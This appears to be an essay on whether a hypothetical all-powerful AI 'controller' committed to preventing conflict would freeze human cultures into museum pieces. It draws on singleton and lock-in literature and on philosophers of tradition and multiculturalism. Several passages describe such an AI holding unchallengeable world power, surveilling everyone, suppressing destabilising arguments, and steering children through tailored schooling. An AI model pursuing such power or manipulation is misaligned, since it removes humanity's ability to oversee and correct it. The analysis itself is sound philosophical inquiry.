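# Preserved cultures and living traditions under an AI controller committed to stability

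## The AI controller and what it would keep stable

An AI controller is a single AI system, or an institution run by AI, that no rival can overpower and that uses its power to prevent conflict. Nobody has built one. Philosophers and AI researchers have discussed the idea since at least the early 2000s, mostly because they worry that separate governments will fail to contain increasingly destructive technologies. A controller could end war, but it would also hold power over every human society, so some people who imagine a benign one also give it the task of looking after the variety of human cultures.

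It is unclear whether an AI controller could deliver both peace and the survival of cultures. Languages, religions and customs have always changed, often through argument, borrowing, schism and rivalry. The controller might leave these processes alone, or it might end up keeping living cultures from changing, as if they were museum exhibits. Much depends on what it holds fixed, and the best-known descriptions of such a system differ widely on that.

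### Singleton, nanny, dictator

*What is a Singleton?*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), gives the most general description. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can block any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A democratic world republic would qualify, as would a world dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful machine. A controller is a singleton run by an AI that aims, among other things, to prevent conflict.

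A singleton need not make its inhabitants alike. Bostrom compares it to a liberal democracy, where people pursue many incompatible goals under one government. A machine singleton might enforce only a few background conditions, such as security, so discreetly that people would hardly notice it. He also gives a practical reason for keeping societies different. When a state today stagnates or adopts a ruinous economic system, rivals overtake it, some of its people emigrate, and reformers can point to better-run neighbours. A bad singleton would have no neighbours to provide this correction, so a good one might maintain a range of societies inside itself as insurance. Societies that never changed would be rather poor insurance, since none of them could try anything new.

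In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed an AI Nanny, a machine somewhat smarter than people, with access to worldwide surveillance and command of a huge force of robots. It would hold off dangerous technology while humanity works out how to handle the Singularity, the point at which machines far more intelligent than humans transform the world. Its built-in goals would include helping to abolish disease and scarcity. It would have a strong inhibition against rewriting its goals, and against any act that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about it in advance. It would also have to hand control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a figure Goertzel admits is somewhat arbitrary.

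That inhibition is the closest the list comes to protecting a culture, but it offers little protection to a small one. It depends on the objection of a strong majority of humanity, so if the nanny banned a rite practiced by a people of 5,000 and the other eight billion humans didn't object, the inhibition wouldn't apply. Goertzel, however, was writing about human survival, not culture. His journal version of the following year, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also considers a nanny that holds off the Singularity forever, which would make the temporary guardian permanent. LessWrong's entry *Nanny AI* cites an argument by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon that programming a safe nanny requires solving most of the problems of programming a fully trustworthy AI. If so, building a nanny would save little work.

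The physicist Max Tegmark (2017), in *Life 3.0*, came closest to describing a controller that protects diversity. In his "benevolent dictator" scenario, a superintelligent AI runs the world, everybody knows it, and most people approve. The AI has divided the Earth into sectors, and people choose which one to live in. Tegmark's examples include a knowledge sector, an art sector, a hedonistic sector, many pious sectors for different religions, and a traditional sector where residents live off the land without worrying about famine or disease. Universal rules ban harming other people, making weapons and trying to create a rival superintelligence. Each sector can add local rules that reflect its own morality. The AI carries out every punishment, because a human who punished another human would break the no-harm rule. Someone who violates a local rule can usually choose between the penalty and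 permanent banishment from the sector. All children learn that other sectors exist and that they may move to them.

This arrangement is generous in many ways, and the right to leave is a serious protection. But the AI drew the sectors, partly because its makers built it to value the human diversity that exists today. Tegmark describes no procedure by which residents could found a new sector or rewrite the rules of an old one. He calls the result a highly enriched zoo environment. Some of his residents wish that humans had more freedom to shape their society, but keep quiet because challenging the machine would be suicidal. Others are outraged by what goes on in the next sector and fear that their children will move there.

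Tegmark also describes a far less intrusive machine, the Gatekeeper, which interferes only as much as it must to prevent a second superintelligence. It would let cultures do as they liked, but it wouldn't stop them from massacring each other, so it falls short of being a controller.

*AGI and World Government* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, describes one way a controller might come about. If the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any task at least as well as a human) moved quickly on to systems far beyond human ability, its lead could make it a de facto world government, whether or not anyone had planned for one. Forethought recommends that any such project start under explicitly interim rules, on the grounds that people will design a better world government after more thought.

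### Why such an institution could last

Regimes that planned to last forever have usually collapsed. Nazi Germany, which Hitler said would last a thousand years, lasted twelve. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI could remove the usual causes of collapse, such as invasion, the death of leaders and internal revolt. Their central claim is that an AI-run institution could pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. The result would be lock-in, an event after which some important feature of the long-run future is very unlikely to change. They argue that this is feasible but say little about how likely it is. They also assume that people will have learned how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, which is highly uncertain.

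The institution must first preserve its goals. A written text is a poor way to do this because it doesn't cover questions its writers never thought of. An AI institution could instead store its goals as whole minds, trained on what the founders wanted in many difficult cases, and consult them whenever a new dilemma came up. Error correction would keep the stored minds exact. Suppose the institution holds three copies of a record, each with a one-in-a-million chance of an error at a given spot, and goes by the majority. It gets that spot wrong only if two copies fail together, which has a probability of about 3 × (10⁻⁶)², or three in a trillion. Two more copies make an error about 300,000 times less likely. This calculation assumes that the copies fail independently, so they must be stored far enough apart that a single earthquake can't damage them all.

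Even with perfect storage, an AI system's values might shift, because it has to keep learning in order to act competently. Forethought proposes giving less power to systems that have been at work for a long time. For a high-stakes decision, the institution would start up fresh copies of the original mind, brief each one differently, and let them confer or vote. Less-informed copies would supervise the more-informed ones. Voting cancels out random drift, but it doesn't protect against an argument that changes the mind of every copy that hears it. An institution that feared such arguments could keep its systems away from them. At the extreme, it could halt philosophy, technology and social change altogether, so that no situation arose that its founders had not foreseen.

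The remaining threats are rebels and rivals. An institution staffed by AI would not need the soldiers and clerks a human dictator relies on, who can desert, and it could run far more loyal AI systems than there are people. Forethought estimates the cost of an extreme case, in which one AI watches each human. In 2022, hardware that probably matched the computing power of a human brain rented for about $10 an hour, and the price should fall far below that.

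Surveillance on that scale goes well beyond what the institution would need. It could plausibly get by with preventing only the following:

- the building of weapons of mass destruction by others
- the rise of another institution of similar economic or military strength
- escape from its domain by settlers heading for uninhabited parts of space

No language, creed or marriage custom appears on this list. Human dictatorships tend to censor ideas, but Forethought thinks an AI institution would probably have no reason to, because a population that disagreed with it still couldn't threaten it. The main exception would be any arguments that could destabilise the AI systems themselves, which the institution might have to stop people from spreading.

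The list is a little too short for a controller because it covers only what could bring the institution down. A controller has also promised to stop militias with rifles, which could kill hundreds of thousands of people without endangering the institution.

Forethought is confident about storage and power, and somewhat less so about preventing drift. It is especially confident that a civilisation could stay stable on Earth for millions of years, because that is compatible with complete stagnation. The easiest kind of stability to guarantee is therefore one in which little happens, and this ought to bother anyone who cares about living cultures.

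### What stays fixed

A controller whose own goals never change need not keep society unchanged. Forethought's examples of goals that an institution could store include ensuring that future civilisations make decisions democratically and ensuring that people revere a particular religion. An institution could hold either goal unchanged for a million years. The religious goal directly fixes part of the culture, but the democratic goal would still be fully met if laws and customs changed in every generation.

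Forethought suggests that it might be good for an institution to be stable against everything except a few "endorsed sources of change", such as democratic voting or moral reflection. Such an institution would survive an uprising but could be changed by a vote. For a small culture, it then matters greatly whose votes and reflections count. If the controller has written a people's customs into its commitments and the only endorsed source of change is a worldwide ballot, that people has to persuade billions of strangers before it can amend them. It can amend them itself if its own deliberations count. Proposals for permanent rules with open contents are attempts to work out arrangements of this kind.

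The promise to keep the peace is just as elastic. Imagine a religious community that falls out over whether women may lead worship.

*Minimal stability* means that there is no mass violence and no rival able to overthrow the controller. A controller with only this aim, something like Bostrom's discreet enforcer, would ignore the quarrel unless the factions began to arm themselves. The factions could still boycott each other's shops, disown their children and build rival temples.

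*Social peace* is minimal stability plus the absence of serious unrest or coercion between groups. Under this standard, the controller steps in when one side riots or forces the other to conform. The no-harm rule of Tegmark's dictator works at roughly this level. The community can still change its doctrine, but the controller, which nobody can overrule by force, has to judge which kinds of pressure amount to coercion. For example, it has to decide whether shunning a cousin who joined the reformers counts.

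*Value stability* is social peace plus the absence of large unplanned changes in what people value. A community may lose it before any open conflict begins. If enough people come to think differently about women and worship, that change is itself what the controller is there to prevent. Forethought's institution that halts philosophy and social change is the extreme example.

### How cultures change

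Researchers on cultural evolution define "culture" very broadly. The Cultural Evolution Society's *What is cultural evolution?* defines it as any information that passes from one individual to another through social learning (imitation, language or teaching) rather than through genes. This includes norms and institutions as well as music and technology. Cultural evolution is change in a population's beliefs and practices through variation, social learning and selection.

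For example, some English speakers used "chid" as the past tense of "chide" and others used "chided", which is variation. People learned whichever form they heard, which is social learning. The regular form is probably easier to remember, so it spread more, which is selection. Over the past 200 years, "chided" has become more common in print and "chid" less common, without anyone planning the change or a war forcing it.

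The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007) reports an objection to the comparison with biology from Joseph Fracchia and Richard Lewontin, who hold that culture has no counterpart to natural selection and that the evolutionary scheme leaves out social power. Many researchers in the field reply that they need only a looser claim, that practices become more or less common over time in ways that one can model. That reply seems reasonable for the past but less convincing for a world with an AI controller, which would have more power over what spreads than any government has ever had.

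Four processes matter most for cultures in that position. Change from within happens when members revise their own practices, as when a congregation rewrites its liturgy. Contact brings in practices from elsewhere through trade, marriage, migration or media. Splitting turns one culture into several. English and Hindi, for example, descend from a common language spoken some 8,000 to 9,000 years ago, which no authority kept from changing. The fourth process is competition, in which groups and their practices gain or lose members, wealth and imitators. A controller would rule out war, which has been one form of competition. Cultural group selection, in which practices spread because the groups that have them survive, grow, attract members or find more imitators, could then work only through peaceful means.

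## Preserved cultures, living traditions and the argument that protection fossilizes

A living tradition is a way of life that its own members can revise, argue over, divide over and abandon. A preserved culture is a way of life that an authority other than its own people keeps in a recognized form. Fossilization is the change from a living tradition to a preserved culture.

These definitions depend on who has power over a way of life, not on its age or appearance. Two villages could perform the same harvest dance, one because the villagers like it and the other because a ministry has written down the steps and forbids any change to them.

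### What makes a tradition living

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's influential account in *After Virtue* (1981) describes a living tradition as "an historically extended, socially embodied argument" about what is good. One of his examples is a hospital. Its staff share a building and procedures, but they carry on a tradition of medicine partly because they keep disagreeing about what good medicine is. MacIntyre thinks the same holds for farms and universities. He concludes that vital traditions "embody continuities of conflict", in a passage that Waggish's *Alasdair MacIntyre on Tradition* reproduces.

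On MacIntyre's account, people who take up a practice must still accept its best current standards, and accept that their own work falls short of them. They can criticise the standards once they have learned them. A beginner on the violin is in no position to reject the standard of playing in tune, though a master might depart from it in an interesting way.

Waggish, a blog, adds that the argument goes on mainly through what people do. One farmer ploughs, the next stops ploughing, and after a few harvests everybody has learned something. According to the blog, trouble starts when members argue endlessly over definitions and try to write down what everyone had understood without writing it down, and the most creative people get bored and leave. This is one blogger's observation, and many religions have argued over definitions for centuries and survived. But a controller that had promised to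 protect a culture would need a definition of that culture from the start.

MacIntyre also claims that a tradition which becomes "Burkean" is always dying or dead. The word refers to Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician whom many conservatives regard as their founder. David McPherson replies in *After Virtue and Conservatism* that this is a caricature. Burke wrote that a state without the means of some change cannot conserve itself, and he was an early defender of rival political parties. Conservatives like McPherson prefer slow, piecemeal change because they think people understand too little about complicated human affairs to redesign them safely.

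MacIntyre and McPherson both expect a healthy tradition to change, and they differ mostly over how fast and how willingly. McPherson also notes that conservatives generally prefer an order that corrects itself to one planned from the centre, so they would have some reason to distrust an AI controller even if it offered to conserve everything they love.

In *The Vindication of Tradition* (1984), Jaroslav Pelikan, a historian of Christianity, drew a related contrast between tradition, "the living faith of the dead", and traditionalism, "the dead faith of the living" (quoted in The Gospel Coalition's *Tradition vs Traditionalism*). In a 1989 interview, excerpted by Harper's in *Pelikan on Tradition and Traditionalism* (2008), he said that traditionalists think nothing should ever be done for the first time, so they look up the answer to every problem in a past that supposedly spoke with one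 voice. People within a tradition also consult the past, but remember "that it is we who have to decide".

Pelikan's main case is John Henry Newman, a nineteenth-century English clergyman. Newman took his inheritance so seriously that his study of the early Church led him to leave the Church of England and become a Catholic. Kirkus Reviews called this case the essence of what Pelikan meant by tradition. An official responsible for maintaining the number of Anglicans would have recorded Newman's conversion only as a loss.

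The historian Eric Hobsbawm used these terms differently. In his introduction to Hobsbawm and Ranger's *The Invention of Tradition* (1983), "custom" means roughly what this report calls a living tradition, and "tradition" means practices that are supposed never to vary. Custom has to appear faithful to precedent, but its content changes. Villagers who claim a right to common land "from time immemorial" may have won it from the landlord quite recently. Hobsbawm also gives the example of judges, whose work is custom and whose wigs and robes are tradition. Lawyers' wigs took on their modern meaning only after other people had stopped wearing them.

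Many invariant practices are also much younger than they look. The British royal Christmas broadcast, for example, dates from 1932. Hobsbawm argues that movements to defend or revive old ways cannot keep the past alive, let alone develop it. The only exception he can imagine, mentioned in passing, is "human natural sanctuaries" where a few remote groups would live as their ancestors did. An AI controller, however, could set up such sanctuaries worldwide.

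### Three tests

These accounts suggest three ways to tell a living tradition from a preserved culture.

1. *Who may revise the practice?* In a living tradition, the participants can change it by their own procedures, without an outsider's permission. This comes from MacIntyre's continuing argument and Pelikan's "we who have to decide".
2. *Does it still serve the participants' own purposes?* These needn't be the original purposes, as the wigs show. They should be goods that people get from the practice itself. If dancers perform only because a ministry pays them, any other job with the same wage would do as well.
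3. *May it end?* None of the three writers states this test outright, but it follows from the power to revise. If people may alter everything about a practice except whether to go on with it, somebody else has settled the biggest question for them.

A practice can pass the third test and still last for a thousand years, because the test depends on whether people could stop and whether they would have to answer to an outside authority if they did. Each test is a matter of degree, and a practice can do well on one and badly on another.

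### Ise, Hebrew and the Amish

Ise Jingu, the most revered Shinto shrine in Japan, looks like an extreme case of preservation. About every 20 years, carpenters build copies of its buildings and demolish the old ones. The first recorded rebuilding was in 690. The Associated Press (2025) reports that the 63rd, which publicly began in 2025 and will end in 2033, will replace all 125 buildings and more than 1,500 garments and ritual objects at a cost of about $390 million. The workers use techniques passed down over generations.

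The people in charge have changed far more than the buildings. According to the Encyclopedia of Shinto's *Shikinensengū*, the imperial court at first sent an agency to direct the work. In the middle ages the court paid for it with a rice tax on the residents of every province. Prolonged warfare then interrupted the ceremony for more than 120 years after 1462. A magistrate ran it under the Tokugawa shoguns, the modern state took it over in 1869, and a religious corporation has been responsible for it since the Second World War. Jordan Sand's *A History of Timelessness* describes how the state recast the shrines in the late nineteenth century as an embodiment of modern imperial power.

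The meaning of the shrines has also changed. Fabio Rambelli's *Floating Signifiers* (2014) describes medieval texts that placed a sacred Buddhist script on the seabed in front of Ise, and others that identified a pillar of the outer shrine with the mountain at the centre of the Buddhist cosmos. People also disagree about why the shrines are rebuilt. During the 1929 round, the shrine's official view was that the gods must live somewhere clean. Critics replied that this would make every shrine that isn't rebuilt polluted. Some thought that early emperors had wanted to shield Ise from Buddhism and foreign influence, and others that the purpose was to maintain the shrine's majesty. Sakurai Katsunoshin, a former senior priest at Ise, attributed the rebuilding to fear of divine punishment.

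Ise passes the second test easily, even though its participants don't agree on what their purposes are. Hundreds of local people still sing as they haul the logs through the streets. It also passes the third test, since the rebuilding lapsed for over a century and people chose to resume it. The result of the first test depends on the period. A religious body decides today, but the state decided between 1869 and 1945, when Ise was much closer to a preserved culture. Nobody could tell those periods apart by inspecting the carpentry. Rambelli thinks exact repetition of the forms has helped people forget how much else has changed, which is a reason not to be too impressed by the continuity.

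Hebrew is the reverse case, in which the form changed a great deal. The linguist Ghil'ad Zuckermann, in *Language Revival and Multiple Causation*, dates the end of spoken Hebrew to the second century AD. Jews kept using it for study and writing, and from the late nineteenth century Eliezer Ben-Yehuda and other revivalists brought it back into everyday speech, according to Unpacked's *Hebrew*. Zuckermann and Holzman describe two popular accounts of what happened, one that the language of the Bible died and was revived, and another that it had never died.

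Zuckermann thinks that modern Hebrew, which he calls "Israeli", is a hybrid. In *Hybridity versus Revivability* (2009) he points out that no unbroken chain of native speakers connects it to the ancient language, and that the revivalists' mother tongues were not Semitic. Many of its ways of forming words, such as blending two words into one, are European. The University of Adelaide's *Vital lessons for the revival of extinct and endangered languages* reports that everyday speech in Tel Aviv sounds quite unlike the Old Testament, and that Zuckermann doesn't consider this a failing.

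Modern Hebrew is alive by all three tests. Its speakers change it every day for reasons of their own, and they could in principle drift away to English. Hobsbawm's remark about revivals looks half right here, because the revivalists created something living but didn't bring back the past. The older Hebrew of the scholars was arguably a living tradition too, though it had a narrower range of uses and nobody spoke it at home. If a controller had taken power in 1880 and promised to protect Hebrew as it found it, it would have been protecting a language of prayer and scholarship, and it might well have classed Ben-Yehuda's project as damage.

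The Amish, who of the three look most like museum exhibits, change slowly and by their own decision. They are a Christian group in North America who drive horse-drawn buggies and wear plain dress. Each congregation follows its own code of conduct, most of it unwritten, which the adult members review twice a year before communion. Many congregations kept the telephone out of the house but later allowed one in a shed outdoors. Young people decide for themselves whether to be baptised, though anyone who leaves after baptism may be shunned. Disagreements over the rules have divided the Amish many times.

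Suppose a controller guaranteed the Amish way of life by making it illegal for them to own cars. Nothing would look different at first, since the congregations already forbid car ownership. But the tradition would be fossilized, because the congregations could no longer change their minds, and a rule they had kept by choice would have become a law imposed by someone else.

Novelty is just as poor a guide. Hobsbawm cites the Nazi party's Nuremberg rallies as a tradition that officials planned and instituted. The rallies were new, and the marchers had no say in the choreography. A controller could similarly commission a new festival for every village each year, and the villages would see plenty of change without having shaped any of it. Colonial officials who wrote down African customs sometimes produced rules that were both new and rigid.

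### The stability route

The first argument that a controller would fossilize cultures starts from the controller's promise to prevent conflict. The argument has four steps, each open to an obvious objection.

1. Living traditions need change from within, contact with outsiders, the freedom to split, and competition for members and imitators. But the Amish do well with fairly little contact, so perhaps no tradition needs all four.
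2. Each of these processes sometimes leads to violence. But most cases don't, and a congregation that divides usually ends up with two buildings and perhaps a lawsuit.
3. The controller cannot tell in advance which cases will turn violent. But it could watch a quarrel develop and step in when one side starts to arm itself.
4. The controller has promised to prevent violence, so it suppresses all four processes. But suppression can cause violence too.

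The argument could apply even to a controller with no views about culture. A cautious official with a strict safety target might reason that reformers enrage the orthodox, that contact brings missionaries as well as merchants, that two groups may claim the same temple after a split, and that competition produces losers. But competition may also weed out bad practices, which is one reason the economist Robin Hanson is wary of a strong world government.

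Much depends on which kind of stability the controller has promised. Under minimal stability, the second step covers only the few quarrels that could lead to mass violence or the controller's overthrow. Under social peace, it also covers quarrels that could lead to riots or coercion, which are much more common. Under value stability, the controller hardly needs the second and third steps, because a large unplanned change in what people value already breaks the promise, even if it happens peacefully.

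A simple calculation with hypothetical numbers gives the third step some support. Suppose that 10 cultural splits occur each year, that the controller plans for 1,000 years, and that it will accept a 1% total chance that any split leads to a catastrophe. If each of the 10,000 splits carries the same independent risk *p*, the chance that none leads to a catastrophe is (1 − *p*)^10,000. For this to be at least 99%, *p* can be no higher than about one in a million.

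That standard is very demanding. If the true risk were one in 10,000 per split, which most people would call safe, the chance of at least one catastrophe over the period would be about 63%. The limit is even stricter for longer plans. Forethought's researchers think an AI-run institution could last for millions of years, and over just one million years the limit in this example falls to about one in a billion per split.

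The controller couldn't establish from experience alone that it had met the target. As a rule of thumb, after *n* trials without an accident, one can be 95% confident that the accident rate is below 3/*n*. To establish a rate below one in a million, the controller would have to observe about three million splits without a catastrophe, which would take 300,000 years at 10 splits a year. It would instead have to rely on its understanding of how quarrels escalate, and be very confident in that understanding.

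Even so, the fourth step doesn't follow. Suppose there are 10,000 splits in 1,000 years, one in 10,000 would end in catastrophe if nobody interfered, and the controller has a warning system that catches 99% of the dangerous ones. The total risk over that period would then be about 1%. If the system also raises a false alarm in 5% of harmless cases, the controller would wrongly block about 500 splits and allow about 9,500. This is hard on the 500, but it is far from suppressing them all. It would be difficult, though, to build a warning system this accurate for an event that may never have happened.

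The calculation also treats suppression as risk-free. A group forbidden to leave its parent church still exists, and now has a grievance against the controller as well. If banning a split leads to catastrophe more than one time in a million, banning every split fails the controller's own target.

A better reply is that the controller could remove the means of escalation and leave the splits alone. A split leads to catastrophe only if it turns violent and the violence then escalates far enough. Suppose that one split in 100 turns violent. That is far more than the controller could tolerate if any fight might grow without limit, but it would still meet its target if no more than one in 10,000 of the violent splits became catastrophic. Factions armed only with fists and kitchen knives can do terrible things to each other, but they can't kill millions of people. A controller that kept armies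 and weapons of mass destruction out of everyone's hands could therefore tolerate many bitter religious splits.

This reply seems strong for minimal stability, but the calculation treats the splits as independent risks when they would all depend on the same system of arms control. If that system failed, every quarrel in the world would become more dangerous at once. The reply is also less useful to a controller that has promised social peace, since people can riot with almost no weapons. It does nothing for value stability, because a disarmed population can still change its religious beliefs.

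### The protection route

The second argument would apply even in a world where nobody fought. It starts from the promise to look after cultural diversity, which is reasonable. McPherson cites the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who defended a bias towards keeping valuable things that already exist, even when something more valuable could replace them. Cohen thought we devalue what we have if we keep it only until something slightly better comes along. On this view, a small language deserves to last even if its speakers could manage equally well in a large one.

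The argument runs as follows:

1. The controller has promised that human cultural diversity will not fall.
2. Diversity falls when cultures lose members.
3. The controller must therefore stop the losses.
4. To stop them, it has to decide what each culture consists of and hold people to it, and this fixes the culture.

The first step depends on exactly what the controller promised, which might have been only to protect people's freedom to keep up their culture. The second may fail because new cultures also form, so the death of one need not lower the total. The third leaves out milder measures, such as relieving the poverty that drives young people away from home. The fourth may fail too, since the members could decide for themselves what their culture consists of and change their answer later.

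These are serious objections, but mild measures are unlikely to stop the losses, because each person's choice seems harmless by itself. A community of 5,000 that loses a net 1% of its members each year falls below 1,000 in about 160 years, yet it loses only 50 people in the first year. Some of them may have married out or moved to a city, and others may have been bored. If better schools and higher incomes don't persuade enough people to stay, a controller with an unconditional promise has to go further. It can pay people to stay, restrict what they learn about life elsewhere, or stop them from leaving. Even the payments could become the main reason anyone takes part, and the culture would then fail the second test.

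Departures are easy to count, but a culture can also disappear while all of its people stay, by changing into something else. To detect that, the controller needs a description of the culture. Suppose a language has 400 speakers, and their children mix it with the language of the next valley. If the mixture counts as the same language, the language has survived; otherwise, preserving it requires correcting the children's grammar. Any fixed description records a culture at a particular date, so later changes will look like losses, including those that members consider improvements. Modern Hebrew, for example, would fail a test based on ancient Hebrew grammar.

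The guarantee itself is also a problem. If the controller ensures that a culture will exist whatever its members want, the culture fails the third test by definition, and members who want to be the last generation have no way to end it. The culture might still pass the other two tests, since its members could be free to rewrite their rituals and pursue their own purposes as long as some recognisable group of them carried on. That would be much milder than freezing every detail, and some communities might gladly accept it in return for protection from a powerful neighbour.

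The promises of stability and diversity restrict a controller more together than separately. A controller that cared only about stability could let a culture die out peacefully, while one that cared only about diversity could make up for the loss by letting new cultures split off from old ones. If both arguments are right, a controller bound by both promises can do neither, and the list of human cultures stays as it was on the day the controller took power.

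## Whether a culture may be guaranteed survival

The protection route depends on a promise that no culture will disappear. In the early 1990s, political philosophers argued over whether a government may make such a promise. Their main example was Quebec, a mostly French-speaking province of Canada surrounded mostly by English speakers.

### The case for survival

The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor, in *The Politics of Recognition* (1992), defended Quebec's right to pass laws that protect French. As he described them at the time, French-speaking and immigrant parents could not send their children to English-language schools, though English-speaking Canadians could. Businesses with more than fifty employees had to operate in French, and commercial signs had to be in French only. The Supreme Court of Canada struck down the sign rule but accepted that Quebec could reasonably require French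 alongside any other language. Quebec then re-enacted the rule under a constitutional clause that lets a legislature override certain court rulings for a limited period.

Many liberals objected that a state should treat its citizens fairly and take no position on what a good life is. Laws that favour French culture do take a position. Taylor thinks it misses the point of these laws to defend them as keeping a public resource, like clean air, available to anyone who wants it, because a language dies if nobody speaks it. Quebec's policies "actively seek to create members of the community" by making sure that the next generation grows up speaking French.

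Taylor's solution is to separate fundamental rights from lesser ones. No collective goal may override life, liberty, due process, free speech or the free practice of religion. The freedom to choose the language of a shop sign matters too, but a society may restrict it for a strong reason, and Taylor thinks the survival of a culture can be one.

This would permit a controller to regulate signs and schools, though not to jail a poet for writing in English. But Taylor demands that we "let cultures defend themselves, within reasonable bounds", and the restrictions he defends came from a government that Quebeckers had elected and could dismiss. That is very different from an outside power preserving a culture without consulting its members.

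G. A. Cohen's bias towards keeping valuable things gives another reason to support a culture's survival. In *Rescuing conservatism*, Cohen (2011) says that beyond the amount of value in something, people may value it as the particular thing it is, or because of their own special relation to it. A woman who loves a language because her grandmother sang in it won't accept a richer language as compensation.

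This is a good reason for a controller not to replace the world's languages with one superbly designed substitute. It is less useful when speakers are replacing their own language. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Finding Oneself in the Other* notes that the bias is not absolute. Harry (2007), in *The Truth in Conservatism*, quotes a passage in which Cohen declined to say how much it should count against other considerations. Philosophers also disagree about what justifies the bias. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, distinguishes three explanations and finds problems with two of them. Cohen also thought that people should accept some things as given instead of shaping them, which would count against a controller that reshaped children to preserve their grandparents' speech.

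### The freedom to say no

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas answered Taylor in an essay in *Multiculturalism* (1994), by Taylor, Appiah and colleagues. He starts out fairly close to Taylor, arguing that people form their identities within a shared culture, so a state can't fully protect a person while that culture falls apart. Individuals therefore have rights to cultural membership, which can justify subsidies, public services and self-administration for a minority. Indigenous peoples have an additional historical claim if a majority culture has taken over their country. None of these claims depends on how impressive the culture is, so a controller wouldn't have to rank the world's cultures.

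But this help is meant to protect the culture's members. Habermas argues that a culture normally continues because the people who grow up in it find it convincing, take it up and develop it themselves. A state can make this possible, for instance by preventing discrimination against members, but it cannot guarantee that it will happen. To be certain that people will accept the tradition, the state would have to take away their freedom to reject it, which they need in order to make the tradition their own.

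Habermas concludes that the conservation of species is the wrong model for cultures. A warden can protect animals without their agreement, but a culture survives only if its members agree to continue it, and they may convert to another way of life.

Habermas also argues from history that modern societies change so fast that rigid ways of life break up. Cultures last only if they draw strength from criticism, from members who break away and from exchanges with strangers. The ways of life of Europe's rural labourers and early factory workers vanished, often with few committed defenders. Nineteenth-century urban culture kept some of its features, but only by transforming itself.

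This prediction is less convincing for a world with an AI controller, which might be able to slow the pace of change. The institution Forethought describes, which halts social change, could perhaps keep a rigid way of life going for a very long time. The moral argument would still apply, because even if the guarantee worked perfectly, the members would have lost the power to refuse.

Habermas's objection seems a little unfair to Quebec. A French speaker in Montreal could speak English at home, read English novels, vote for a party that would repeal the language laws, or move to Toronto. The laws pushed people towards French without removing the choice. Taylor does write of keeping a culture distinct "not just now but forever", but no elected government can guarantee that. An AI controller might be able to, so the objection applies much better to it than to Quebec.

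In the same volume, the philosopher K. Anthony Appiah agrees with Taylor that a state may pursue collective goals, but rejects a culture's survival through indefinite future generations as one of them. He imagines solving Canada's problems by paying a group of unrelated people on a South Pacific island to carry on French Canadian culture. This would not satisfy French Canadians in Quebec, who want their own descendants to carry it on. Survival is therefore a demand on particular people, most of whom do not exist yet. Appiah compares this demand to that of parents who insist on arranging their daughter's marriage. If we side with the daughter, we should also side with a generation whose elders want to impose a way of life on it, and even more so with later generations.

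Appiah doesn't think parents can stand back, because children don't start out with values of their own and somebody has to supply some. A culture that raises children who want to keep it can survive without violating anybody's autonomy. He also thinks the state should protect children's autonomy against their parents and churches, so a controller that followed Appiah would interfere more in some communities than one that followed Taylor.

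An AI controller running the schools could formally satisfy Habermas by leaving every child free to reject the culture, while tailoring the lessons so well to each child that none ever did. This would in effect guarantee the culture's survival. Even the lessons about other sectors under Tegmark's benevolent dictator are only a partial safeguard, because a skilful enough teacher could make those sectors sound dreadful.

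### What exactly would survive

Will Kymlicka, another Canadian philosopher, values a culture as a context of choice, the background that gives people options in life and helps them make sense of those options. He separates this background from the culture's character at a given moment. *Rethinking Culture* (Patten, 2011) illustrates the distinction with Kymlicka's example of the Quiet Revolution, when Quebec rapidly became much more secular in the mid-twentieth century. The culture's character changed dramatically, but Kymlicka holds that its underlying structure persisted, so the culture survived.

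A controller that protected only the structure could let Quebeckers abandon their faith, rewrite their laws and take up any music they liked, which is much better than holding the culture to a fixed description. Taylor points out that Kymlicka's argument may justify helping living people who can flourish only within a culture under pressure, but doesn't justify measures to keep that culture going through indefinite future generations. Taylor considers this limit a defect because French Canadians and Indigenous peoples ask for their cultures to survive, but it looks more like a sensible precaution for a controller that may last a million years.

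A culture's structure is hard to identify, and Patten complains that Kymlicka never properly explains how to do it. If the controller went by typical beliefs and values, it would again be protecting the culture's character, and members disagree about those beliefs and values anyway. Patten proposes instead that people share a culture when a common set of formative conditions has shaped them. A controller that adopted this account would look at who brings up whom, and wouldn't need to check what the children end up believing.

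That seems the most workable of these definitions, but an AI controller would make it harder to apply. If the controller designs the schools on both sides of a mountain range, the children on each side share one of the strongest influences on their lives. By Patten's measure, the two cultures have then begun to merge, even if their festivals look very different.

Jeremy Waldron doubts that people need to draw their choices from one particular culture. In *Minority Cultures and the Cosmopolitan Alternative* (1992), he uses the novelist Salman Rushdie's picture of the modern self to argue that a person can live well on a mixture of stories, customs and ideas from many places. He warns that communities in the real world "do not come ready-packaged", and that loyalty to them may involve old hatreds as well as customs.

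Kymlicka replied that cultural materials mean something to people only as part of a shared vocabulary, embodied in common practices and language. Patten finds this unconvincing, because people who start with little in common can still have a meaningful conversation.

Waldron is surely right that many people flourish on a mixture of cultures, but it doesn't follow that everyone would. Such mixtures also depend on people who keep particular traditions going, as a Londoner who loves Irish fiddle tunes and Japanese cooking relies on the many people who kept up one or the other. As a policy, Waldron's view would leave a controller with little to do for cultures beyond keeping the peace and protecting individual choice.

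*The Ethics and Politics of Cultural Preservation* (Jeffers, 2015) defends preservation against Waldron. Jeffers considers it praiseworthy to preserve a culture so that a cultural group continues to exist, and sometimes obligatory as part of resisting colonialism and racism. This is a good reason for members to preserve their culture but a poor reason for an all-powerful controller to make them do it, because preserving a culture on the controller's orders would hardly count as resistance.

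### Three policies for a dying language

A controller that cares about a culture could adopt any of three policies:

- *Guaranteeing survival.* It makes sure that the culture continues, whatever the members come to want.
- *Securing the conditions.* It makes sure that members who want to carry on are able to, and accepts the result if they stop.
- *Leaving the culture alone.* It keeps the peace and otherwise neither helps nor hinders.

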